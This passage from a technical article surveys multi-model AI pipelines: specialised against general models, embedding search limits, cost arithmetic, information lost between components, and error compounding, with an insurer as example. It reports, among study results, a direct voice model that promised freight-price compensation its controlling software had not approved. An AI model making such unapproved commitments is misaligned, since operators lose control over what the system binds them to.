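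Sakana released two successors in September. *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (Sakana AI, 2026) reports that Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, one of them Sakana's internal coding test. Its pool did not include Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, three of the strongest models of the time. Fugu Max is designed for low cost and draws on a larger pool with many open and specialised models. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and Sakana says the output price is 40 to 60% below those of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. The cost of a finished job would be more useful to an operator than the price per token, since a system that calls several models can use more tokens to reach the same answer.

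## Where specialised models beat general ones, and where they do not

A pool of models helps a controller only if some of them do a sub-task better than the general-purpose model, or equally well for less money. Whether such models exist depends on the sub-task. Small specialised models are the best at reading ordinary document pages, and vector search requires an embedding model. In coding, the strongest models are now general ones, and specialised models are used mainly as fast helpers. On science questions, some specialised models do worse than a general model of the same size and origin.

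### Reading documents

The vision model in the insurer's pipeline processes photographs of cars, but much of an insurer's visual work involves documents such as repair invoices, police reports and scanned policies. Developers usually make a document reader by training a small general-purpose model further. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba did this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 72 million examples of pages, forms, receipts and charts. Then they trained five larger models, each for one family of tasks, and had the small model learn from all five. Finally, they rewarded the small model for matching a reference, scoring text by its characters, tables by structure and content, and formulas by their appearance.

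The output also differs from a general model's. OvisOCR3 can return a page as a list of records that a program can use directly. Each record gives a region's coordinates, its category (one of 24) and its content, with tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX. The model takes up 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary laptop.

The usual test is OmniDocBench v1.6, which has 1,651 pages of ten document types, according to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026). Its overall score is

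(100 · (1 − E) + F + T) / 3

where E is the share of text that would need editing to match the reference, F the score for formulas and T the score for tables. OvisOCR3 has E = 0.0261, F = 97.66 and T = 95.16, which gives 96.74. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) puts Xiaomi's own reader, also with 0.8 billion parameters, at 96.83 and the slightly larger TeleOCR at 96.87. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, the best general models reached 93.70, Gemini 3 Pro 92.91 and GPT-5.2 only 86.59. Most of those general models were a generation or more old by then, so the gap to the current ones may be smaller.

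Three other tests are harder to prepare for. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages newly generated so that no model could have seen them in training. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded one, and one that was photographed or passed through social media. *Dr. DocBench* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,514 pages from books in 52 subjects, and some of the pages contain chemical structures or sheet music. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,317 pages and scores errors by their consequences.

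| Test | Best specialised system | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | TeleOCR (1.2 billion parameters), 96.87 | Qwen3.8-Max and Ovis2.6-30B-A3B, 93.70 |
| PureDocBench | OvisOCR3 (0.8 billion), 82.31 | Qwen3.8-Max, 80.56 |
| Dr. DocBench | MinerU 2.5 (1.2 billion), 54.37 | GPT-5.5, 61.94 |
| ParseBench-2 | LlamaParse (Agentic Plus), 90.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.7 |

A high score on OmniDocBench is a poor predictor of accuracy on new pages. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a reader with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 96.34 there and 59.33 on PureDocBench. Specialists also lost more accuracy than general models when image quality dropped. General models scored 9.3 points lower on average on photographed pages than on clean ones, while specialists scored 13 to 14 points lower. TeleOCR had the best score of all 58 models on clean pages, 87.16, but lost 18 points on photographed ones.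 OvisOCR3, which was trained on photographed and damaged pages, lost only 7.8 points, about half as much as its predecessor.

Its 1.75-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is less secure. Alibaba makes both models and produced both scores. When Xia and colleagues ran PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 themselves, they got 65.44, six points more than the benchmark's creators did, and that difference is much larger than the lead.

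Dr. DocBench is the only one of the four tests where general models are clearly ahead. Yang and colleagues kept only documents on which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, MinerU and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed. This favours models outside that trio, but Gemini still scored 60.13. MinerU still had the best score for tables, 55.85 against 51.98 for the best general model. The test predates the newest document-reading models, so it shows a weakness of specialists in mid-2026 that later training may have reduced.

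ParseBench-2 comes closest to what an insurer needs. On older tests, a wrong digit barely lowers the score of a long page, although paying €1,350 on a claim for €1,250 is a serious mistake. Doulcet and colleagues designed their scoring so that one critical error, such as a changed amount, lowers the score by at least ten points, however long the page is. In one case, a reader from Mistral invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave its output 98.6, the same score as a correct output, while the new measure gave it 58.7.

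On this test, LlamaParse's best version cost 2.8 cents a page and Claude Opus 5.5 cost 6.5 cents. LlamaParse's cheapest version cost 0.4 cents, a sixteenth of Opus's price, and scored 84.6, which was 1.1 points lower than Opus. Opus was the best of all systems at plain text and almost level on tables. The best LlamaParse version's lead comes mostly from charts, where it scored 92.6 and Opus scored 74.1. Without charts, the lead falls from 4.4 points to 1.5. By default, several systems described charts instead of extracting the numbers, so different instructions might close part of the gap. LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, also wrote the test, so the price advantage is easier to trust than the ranking, which depends on how the company weighs errors.

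Some document readers also divide the work internally, splitting the page into regions and then transcribing each one. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) reports that this helped a model that was weak at whole pages, raising its formula score on OmniDocBench from 91.71 to 96.30 and its table score from 88.67 to 93.56. Further training removed the need for splitting in OvisOCR2, which reads the whole page in one step and scored 96.58, beating the leading readers that split it.

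### Finding text with embeddings

A general-purpose model that writes text does not produce one list of numbers per document, so a vector search needs an embedding model. Developers commonly make one from a general language model, as Alibaba did with its Qwen3 Embedding models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in 2025. They train it on matching pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it, to minimise

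L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d) / τ) ]

Here q is the question, d⁺ the matching passage and s their similarity, usually the cosine. The sum runs over the matching passage and a batch of wrong ones, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the training favours clear separation. The loss falls as the matching passage moves closer to the question and the wrong ones move away.

The operator computes the document embeddings in advance, so each query needs only one new embedding, and an index finds the nearest stored ones without comparing the query with every one. If an insurer has 10,000 clauses of 100 tokens each, a general model that read them all would process a million tokens per claim, which costs $2 at $2 per million tokens. The embedding model would process only the few words of the damage list.

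Representing each clause by the same list of numbers for every query limits which combinations of clauses a search can return. If each embedding is a single number and three clauses have the values 1, 2 and 3, a query can rank them only in ascending or descending order. The top two can therefore be 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but at any fixed length, a large enough collection will have some that no query can return.

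Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) made this precise in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They write the relevant pairs as a table A with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing 1 where the document is relevant and 0 elsewhere. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, embeddings need at least

d ≥ rank±(2A − 1) − 1

numbers each, where rank± is the smallest rank of any matrix with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. To find practical limits, they dropped language altogether and adjusted the numbers directly until every pair of documents was the top result for some query. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that this stops working at about 500,000 documents for embeddings of 512 numbers, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. Real models should do worse, since they have to derive their numbers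 from text.

The LIMIT test by Weller and colleagues has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Exactly two documents answer each query. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. The best embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, found more than 90%. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, only the 46 documents, it answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

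The geometric limit does not fully explain this failure. By the team's own estimates, 46 documents are far too few to reach that limit even with short embeddings, so much of the problem must lie in how models turn text into numbers. Training on similar examples barely helped. The test also suits BM25, since the word in the query always appears in the right documents. In the insurer's case, the damage list uses the word "rust" while the policy uses "gradual deterioration", so word matching alone would find nothing. The study gives an operator good reason to run word matching alongside embeddings rather than in place of them.

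A general model in a harness can also search by itself. It looks for a word with an ordinary text-search program, opens the files that contain it, and tries other words if the results are not useful. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told the *Latent Space* podcast in May 2025 that an early version had used a vector index and that letting the model search worked much better. He said the team judged this mostly on its impressions, with some internal benchmarks. Dropping the index also removed the need to update it as the code changed.

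Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported evidence in favour of embeddings in *Improving agent with semantic search* (November 2025). It compared agents that had only text search with agents that also had its own embedding model. The embedding model raised accuracy on questions about a codebase by 12.5% on average (6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the general model). The effect was much smaller in live use, where users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor sells the product that benefits from this result, but its finding is compatible with Anthropic's that embeddings help less when a model can search repeatedly, and help most in large collections. Text search also suits code better than policies or customers' letters, because programmers reuse exact names. Evidence from code therefore probably understates what embeddings do for an insurer.

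### Writing code

Coding models began as specialists. OpenAI made the first Codex in 2021 by training a version of GPT-3 further on public code, and Meta did the same with Llama 2 in 2023 to make Code Llama. Developers have since tended to merge coding models with general ones. DeepSeek combined its coding and chat models into DeepSeek-V2.5 in September 2024. OpenAI returned to a separate coding model with GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, then built the Codex line's coding abilities into its main model with GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

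Perplexity and Sakana both gave coding to general-purpose models. A coding agent has to read requests, documentation, error messages and sometimes screenshots before it changes any code, so a model that can handle only code lacks much of what the job requires. Separate coding models have persisted where speed or price matters more than a small gain in quality. Cursor released its own, Composer, in October 2025 and promoted it mainly for its speed.

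Specialists have a clearer advantage on small mechanical parts of the job, such as applying an edit, where a strong model sketches a change and a second model rewrites the file to include it. In *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second* (2024), Cursor described a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tuned for this. Most of a file stays the same, so the software offers the old text as a draft and the model checks many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. This made it about 13 times as fast as the same model running normally. The sub-task has since become less necessary because general models learned to write an edit as an exact replacement, which ordinary code can apply.

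Specialised models can also do well at searching a codebase. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, observed that agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn finding relevant code. It trained SWE-grep, released in October 2025, to run up to eight searches at once for at most four rounds and return only a list of files and lines. By Cognition's measurements, SWE-grep found the right code about as well as leading general models in a tenth of the time. Part of that speed came from special hardware, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The task still suits a specialised model because the answer is short and a program can score it against the files that programmers changed.

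### Sorting, extracting and routine writing

Much language work inside a pipeline is classification, where the model picks one label from a fixed list. A safety classifier, for instance, decides whether a message is harmful before the main model answers it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, trained one with 4 billion parameters for six languages. It came within one point of the strongest open classifier on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, and flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They compared it with other open classifiers but not with a frontier model, so the result shows that small models can do the job, but not whether a large one would do it better. They also give a time of a millisecond or less per verdict, but for a chip nobody has manufactured yet.

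Extraction fills named fields from a text, such as the date, garage and total on an invoice. Xia and colleagues trained OvisOCR3 with a penalty for filling fields that should stay empty, a mistake that a pipeline can easily pass on as fact. OvisOCR3 beat four other small document readers on all four extraction tests, by between 0.26 and 9.5 points, but those tests included no general frontier models. On ParseBench-2, which did, the best score on forms was 81.8 for LlamaParse and 77.8 for Opus 5.5, so extraction remains unreliable for both specialised and general systems.

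Getting the format right used to be a strong reason to tune a small model. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, describe a method that largely removes this reason. While the model writes, the software blocks every token that would break the required format, so the output always has the right fields. This works for large and small models alike, but it doesn't check whether the values are correct, so an excess of €3,000 instead of €300 would pass. Sharma and Mehta also claim that small models used this way cost a tenth to a hundredth as much per token, but their table of costs and success rates carries the note "fill with your measurements", so the table cannot serve as evidence.

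For routine writing, such as the letter to the driver, the reason to use a specialist is mostly cost. Earlier components supply the facts, and the letter has to state them correctly in a set tone. A small general model with a template may be enough, and Aider already uses a cheaper model to write its commit messages for the same reason. Sharma and Mehta would keep large models for combining long and varied material, answering questions that need broad knowledge, and making safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar conditions. A letter refusing a claim after a fatal accident would belong in that last group.

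### The estimates behind the case for small models

The best-known general argument for this arrangement comes from Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small language model as one that runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. They argue that agents use only a narrow part of a large model's abilities, because long prompts and strict formats confine it to a few repeated tasks. A small model tuned for those tasks should therefore be enough, with a large one kept for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

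They also propose a way to convert an existing agent to small models. The operator records the agent's calls to the large model, removes private data and groups similar calls into tasks. The operator then tunes a small model for each task, using roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeats the process as new records come in. This is attractive because the agent's normal operation produces the training data.

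Belcak and colleagues cite an estimate from other publications that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. This roughly follows from size, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token needs computation in proportion to their number, and the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion but uses 18 billion per token, about 2.6 times as many as the small model, although the operator still has to keep all 320 billion in memory. Compared with such a model, the saving would probably be well below tenfold.

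Their other figures concern how many calls a small model could take over: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. These are estimates too. Belcak and colleagues judged what each agent uses its model for, and did not replace any calls and measure the result. Even if both sets of estimates hold, the total saving is smaller than "10 to 30 times" suggests. If a share f of equally expensive calls moves to a model that costs 1/k as much, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

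1 − f + f / k

If 60% of calls move to a small model that is 10 times cheaper (f = 0.6, k = 10), the bill falls to 46% of its original size. If the small model is 30 times cheaper, the bill falls to 42%. The difference is small because most of the remaining bill comes from calls that stay with the large model. Across the three agents, the saving ranges from 36% to 68%. It would be lower if the calls that are easiest to replace are also the shortest.

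Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that small specialised models may not be cheaper to run because they sit idle more often, and they call the matter unsettled. A provider can keep a large general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialist for one company's invoices sits idle at night. A small model that costs a twentieth as much per request at full load loses that advantage if it is busy only 5% of the time and the large one is always busy.

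Paul and Nandy's AgentRouter offers some measured support for specialised models, since few of its steps needed the strongest model. But its cheaper tiers were smaller general models, so the result supports using small models for easy steps and does not show whether tuning them for a subject helps.

### Specialists in physics and chemistry

Marjanović, Xu and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of Copenhagen tested this in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026). They compared 23 models with between 2 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters on difficult science questions. Three of the models share a base, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One is Meta's general version, one specialises in cosmology and one in chemistry.

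The general version did better than the specialists in every scientific field, with especially large leads in physics and chemistry. The specialists solved some questions that it missed, but these were spread about evenly across all fields. A router that sent chemistry questions to the chemistry model would therefore have lowered the score. The specialists also showed no clear advantage over a general model from another family.

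The result has limits. The cosmology model dates from 2024, and its developer built it to assist cosmologists, not to solve physics exam problems. None of the models could use tools. A chemistry model might still be better at the particular tasks its developers trained it for. But the comparison shows that an operator can't infer a model's abilities from its label. The word "chemistry" in a description indicates what the model trained on, and the operator still has to test what it does well. HuggingGPT used such descriptions to choose models.

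Marjanović and colleagues mostly studied how the size of the pool affects results. They chose groups of 3 to 20 models in eight ways, such as by accuracy, by size or by how different their correct answers were. They combined each group with a router, a majority vote or a judge model that picked the best answer. Bigger groups looked better when an oracle did the choosing. In practice, adding models nearly always lowered the result relative to the best single model in the group, and the drop was larger with voting and judging than with routing.

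There were exceptions. Groups from one model family did best overall, and some Gemma 4 groups beat their best member. On one test, having a judge choose among the most accurate models raised the score by about 2 points. Running a single model several times was more dependable. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best single model got 29.4% right with one answer, 32.2% with a vote over five of its answers, and 36.5% when a judge chose among the five. An operator who could afford five calls per question would have done better to make them all to one good model than to five different ones.

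This seems to conflict with Sakana's results, where a mixed pool of models beat its best member. Sakana trained its coordinator and used a few models of similar strength, while Marjanović and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and included many weak models. A weak model adds wrong answers to a vote in every field where it has no special strength.

### What predicts that a specialist will win

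OvisOCR3 and the chemistry model both started from a small general model and received further training, with opposite results. On the English part of OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in images, OvisOCR3 scored 65.9, compared with 41.5 for the model it started from.

One difference is whether the input contains the answer. When a model reads an invoice, everything it needs is on the page, and 0.8 billion parameters are enough to learn to copy it out. A hard chemistry question requires knowledge and reasoning that the question doesn't supply. A small model has less room for these, and narrow training may displace them. OvisOCR3's results on OCRBench v2 show the same difference, with a score of 87.7 for extracting related pieces of information from an image and 34.6 for mathematical calculation.

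Specialist models also depend on training that covers the cases they will meet. In a test by Xia and colleagues on tables that continue on the next page, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 recognised 28% of the page pairs where a table continued and MinerU2.5-Pro 43%, though both are excellent on single pages. The general Qwen3.8-Max recognised 99%. OvisOCR3, which had trained on such tables, recognised 98% and raised fewer false alarms. A specialist can match a general model on an unusual case if its developers anticipated it, but a general model often handles cases that nobody anticipated. A specialist therefore suits an insurer whose invoices come from 30 familiar garages better than one that receives whatever customers send.

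Specialised models also benefit when their output is easy to score exactly. A program can compare a transcription, a list of files or a label with the right answer millions of times, and developers can train a small model directly on that score. It is much harder to write such a program for a fair letter or a sensible repair plan. Automatic scoring also lets the operator notice when a new general model has overtaken the specialised one on a sub-task.

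Whether a specialised model is worth its upfront cost depends on volume. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 to train and test its own invoice reader, which then costs 0.4 cents a page, compared with 6.5 cents for a frontier model. At a saving of 6.1 cents a page, the reader pays for itself after about 328,000 pages. An insurer that reads a million pages a year would recover the money in about four months. One that reads 50,000 would need about six and a half years, so it would do better to buy a ready-made reader or use the general model it already has.

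## What is lost when one model hands work to another

A cheap and accurate invoice reader can still cause expensive mistakes, because every later component works from its output and not from the invoice. At each handoff, the first component may leave out something that a later one needs, and its mistakes become part of the later one's input.

### What a caption leaves out

Suppose the insurer's vision model reduces each photograph to a one-line caption, such as "mark along the sill". The mark could be rust, which the policy excludes, or a fresh scrape from the bollard, which it covers. If 70% of the marks with this caption are rust and nothing else in the claim tells the two apart, the later components can do no better than treat them all as rust and be wrong about 30% of these claims. A more capable model later in the pipeline would not help, because it would receive the same text in both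 cases.

Information theory calls the general rule the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source. Let W be the true condition of the car, P the photographs and C a caption written from the photographs alone. Then

I(W; C) ≤ I(W; P)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, a clear photograph removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty about each mark and the caption removes none. The same limit applies to anything that later components compute from C.

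The two sides are equal if the caption keeps everything in the photographs that bears on the damage, even if it omits the weather. The rule limits only the information available, not how well a model uses it. A model that is poor at reading images may do better with a good caption than with the image itself. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model answered over 75% of visual reasoning questions correctly from captions that stronger models had written.

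Captions do worse when they are written before anyone knows the question. *Read Before You Use* (2026) replaced 245 stored images, each sufficient to answer a question, with captions. Only 60.8% of the captions by GPT-4o-mini and 67.3% of those by the small Qwen3-VL-4B contained enough to answer the question. In one case, the question depended on some dates on a whiteboard being crossed out, which the captions did not mention. An insurer could use the method of *CaptionQA* (2025) to measure how much information its own captions lose. The method gives a text-only model a caption of each image and about 50 questions about that image.

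### Transcribing speech or processing the sound directly

Voice agents offer the best evidence on this kind of loss, because companies build them both as pipelines and as single models. A transcribe-first system passes the caller's words from a speech recogniser to a language model, and the reply to a speech synthesiser. Engineers also call this a cascade, but it is unrelated to the cascades that try a cheap model first. A direct speech model takes in the sound itself and usually produces sound as well.

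Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines what a transcript loses as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. The loss is near zero if the task is to identify the topic of a news story, and larger if it is to detect sarcasm. A direct model therefore has the most to gain where tone matters, but it often fails to act on the tone.

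Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four direct systems on calls where the caller's words and tone of voice called for opposite actions. In all five runs, each system ended an emergency callback with a crying caller who insisted that nothing was wrong. In 19 of 20 runs, the systems approved a bank transfer that the caller authorised in a frightened voice. When asked outright, three of the four reliably detected the distress, fear or sarcasm.

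*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a larger test, which keeps the caller's words fixed across 183 scenarios and changes only the sound. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the protective hold that the rules require. Across calls that needed such protection, 28 systems that process the audio directly carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a system that transcribes first. Direct access to the audio removes the limit that a transcript imposes, but only 11 of the 23 systems that Mangla could also run on a transcript made measurable use of the sound.

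The transcript can also lose ordinary words, including the most important ones. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) had three agents negotiate freight prices against the same recordings of a haulier. Two were transcribe-first agents, built with the Pipecat and LiveKit frameworks, and the third used GPT-Live, OpenAI's direct model.

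| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Error rate on all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on sums of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls where an "ok" spoken over the agent closed a deal | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Calls where the agent offered compensation that its software had not recorded | 16 of 77 | 20 of 77 | 61 of 77 |

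In one line the haulier corrects himself from 18,000 pesos to 18,500. The recogniser usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model went on with 18,000. Among the replies that showed which sum the agent had understood, the transcribe-first agents had the wrong sum in 11 of 12 and GPT-Live in none of 7. The last row of the table shows a weakness of GPT-Live, which can talk while it waits for its software to approve an offer and often promised things that the software had not approved. The study used one speaker's recordings. GPT-Live is also a different conversational model from the one in the other two agents, so the table compares whole products and not only ways of handling sound.

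Billa removed that difference by pairing a recogniser with the same language model used inside each open direct system. On tasks that need only the words, the transcribe-first systems matched or beat all three open direct models. On judging sentiment, even Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the strongest transcribe-first system to 5.6 points behind it when there were loud background voices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current ones.

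*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Mélançon and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on full customer-service calls. Adding a French accent and café noise reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 19 points for transcribe-first systems and by no more than 5 for direct ones. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Billa's tasks required a category, which a system can usually identify even if it misses a few words, while a flight change fails if one character of the booking code is wrong. Across the seven transcribe-first systems in *EVA-Bench*, accuracy on names and codes correlated strongly with completed tasks (r = 0.93). Direct models also get exact words wrong. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a direct model understood the request but replaced "rap" with "rock", while the transcribe-first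 system got the word right.

The two designs differ less in speed than one might expect. In the freight test, GPT-Live's lead over Pipecat was within the margin of error, and any call to outside software added about a second to the response times of all three systems. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) describes a transcribe-first system that starts each stage before the previous one finishes. It produced its first sound in about 755 milliseconds, compared with 702 for a direct model. But Bogavelli and colleagues found that the most accurate transcribe-first systems took more than five seconds to answer when they had to call outside software, so a pipeline may have to use a weaker language model to keep pace.

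Direct models now lead on difficult calls. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems on 100 calls to an electricity company. The four best were all direct models and completed 38 to 45% of calls, while the best of the other ten completed 36%. Six systems that shared one language model ranged from 17 to 36%, so the other components and how engineers connect them can matter as much as the choice between a direct model and a pipeline.

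### How errors add up

If a pipeline has five stages and each succeeds 97% of the time, the whole succeeds in

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859

or about 86% of cases. Now add a check after each stage that catches and repairs 80% of its errors. The failure rate per stage falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the whole succeeds in 0.994⁵ ≈ 0.970, or 97% of cases. The checks recover nearly everything that the chain lost.

This calculation treats every error as fatal, although a wrong shade of paint in the damage list may not affect the payout. It also assumes that a stage fails equally often whatever happened before it, and that the checks never spoil a correct result. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if each check also turns 1% of correct results into wrong ones, the success rate drops to 98.4% per stage and about 92% for the whole pipeline.

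Stages also tend to fail on the same cases, such as blurred photographs, so the pipeline's overall accuracy is higher than the formula suggests. Suppose one claim in ten is hard, and each stage succeeds on 79% of hard claims and 99% of easy ones. Each stage still averages 97%, but the pipeline now handles 0.9 × 0.99⁵ + 0.1 × 0.79⁵ ≈ 89% of claims correctly, because its failures are concentrated in the hard claims. If every stage failed on exactly the same claims, the pipeline would handle 97% correctly.

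Errors that a stage shares with its check lower the pipeline's success rate. If the check misses what the stage misses and repairs only 30% of errors, five stages succeed 90% of the time instead of 97%. In Billa's experiment, when a direct speech model and a transcribe-first system with the same language model both misjudged the topic of a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In most of those cases the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model they shared. A check built on the same model as the stage it checks may therefore repair far fewer errors than its general accuracy suggests. A program that recalculates the payout, or a comparison with the sum on the garage's invoice, is more likely to fail on different cases from the stage.

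Meyer and colleagues' trial runs allow a rough test of whether success rates multiply. Their reference agent completed 84% of calls with a single request. If requests succeeded or failed independently, it should have completed 70% of calls with two requests, 59% with three and 50% with four. It actually completed 74%, 63% and 25%. The predictions were close for two and three requests but double the actual rate for four, although the longer calls also contained different requests, which may have been harder.

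That agent was a single system handling several requests in turn, so errors accumulate in long jobs whether or not the work passes between models. A pipeline also loses information at each interface, but the interfaces give the operator obvious places to put checks. Gravara and colleagues point out that every check adds delay and cost.

### When a better component makes the system worse

The calculation also implies that improving any stage improves the whole. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a third component chose the best one. Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct each component's output on 1,000 photographs, ran the rest of the system on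 the corrected output, and had other people judge the captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| Everything | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop was only seven photographs, but adding those corrections to the corrected objects also lowered the score. A better list did not always help the language model. For a photograph of a teddy bear in glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the computer removed, the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead, which was less accurate than the original caption. The final choice of caption turned out to matter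 more than the detector, although the system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most.

Retraining the later components, which stayed as they were in that experiment, may not solve the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Fixes That Fail*. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better and a later model worse, even after the later model has trained on the new output. In their test system, one model estimated distances from a pair of cameras, and two others used the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. A new training objective cut the distance model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After they retrained two types of detector, car detection scores fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100 with one type and from 33.6 to 32.8 with the other. Pedestrian detection scores fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first type and hardly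 changed with the second.

The reasons differed for cars and pedestrians. The new distance model was better at close range but worse beyond 20 metres, where most cars are, so its average had improved on points that mattered less to the car detector. The pedestrian detectors should have benefited, because they were tested only on people within 20 metres. But they had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this probably spoiled what they learned about people's shapes. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new distance model helped both types of detector, raising their scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

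Errors in two components can also cancel out. If the insurer's vision model exaggerates dents and an engineer has compensated by lowering the repair prices, a more accurate vision model will make payouts too small. Testing changes one at a time doesn't rule out such interactions. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that received seven changes at once, each safe by itself. Together they reversed its balance between recognising real images and recognising fakes, and ten further rounds of changes did not restore it. An operator therefore has to retest the whole pipeline after each replacement or batch of changes, even if every component has passed its own test.

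### Richer interfaces and tuning for the final result

The simplest way to lose less information is to pass more of it to the next model. The vision model could report its confidence, where on the car the damage is and what else the mark might be, and attach a close-up. To measure how much a better interface might achieve, Mangla added a written description of the caller's voice to the transcript. A text-only model given this description acted correctly on 76% of emotional calls, while no direct system without it exceeded 57%. The 76% is an upper limit, because the description came from the instructions used to generate the voice, not from a component that had to analyse the sound. When Mangla used a real transcriber that adds tags for emotions and background sounds, the gain from the audio was only about 6 points.

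Even with a wider interface, somebody must foresee what later components will need. Passing the original input along with the summary avoids this. The insurer's letter-writing model would then receive the photographs as well as the damage list. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing a similar change that gives the language model access to the photograph. Passing on the photographs costs more per claim and requires a model that can read images, which reduces the savings from using a narrow one. The model also may not use what it receives. Bartelds and colleagues told their systems not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress. Most of the bank transfers requested in a frightened voice then went to a human, but the crying callers still got the same treatment in all but one run.

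An operator can also tune the components together. DSPy, a framework that Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, does this for prompts. The developer declares what each model call receives and returns, and supplies example tasks and a way to score the final result. An optimiser runs the whole pipeline on the examples, collects the intermediate outputs from runs that scored well, and adds them to the prompts as demonstrations. A later optimiser, MIPRO, also writes several candidate instructions for each stage and searches for the combination with the best final score. GEPA, from 2025, uses a language model to read the records of runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompts.

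For the insurer, the final score could be the difference between the computed payout and the one an experienced assessor would approve. An optimiser might then prompt the vision model to always state whether a mark looks old, even though no test of the vision model alone would have rewarded that. The method doesn't need access to a model's parameters, so it works with models the insurer rents. But it cannot pass on information that the interface has no room for, and the prompts may need retuning when one of the models changes.

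### Joint training and the example of self-driving cars

Joint training goes further and adjusts the models' parameters. During training, the error in the final result passes backwards through every component, so the first one learns to keep what the last one needs. If nothing else constrains the interfaces, they turn into lists of numbers that no person can read. To keep them readable, developers can add a penalty for errors in each intermediate output:

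L = L_final + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

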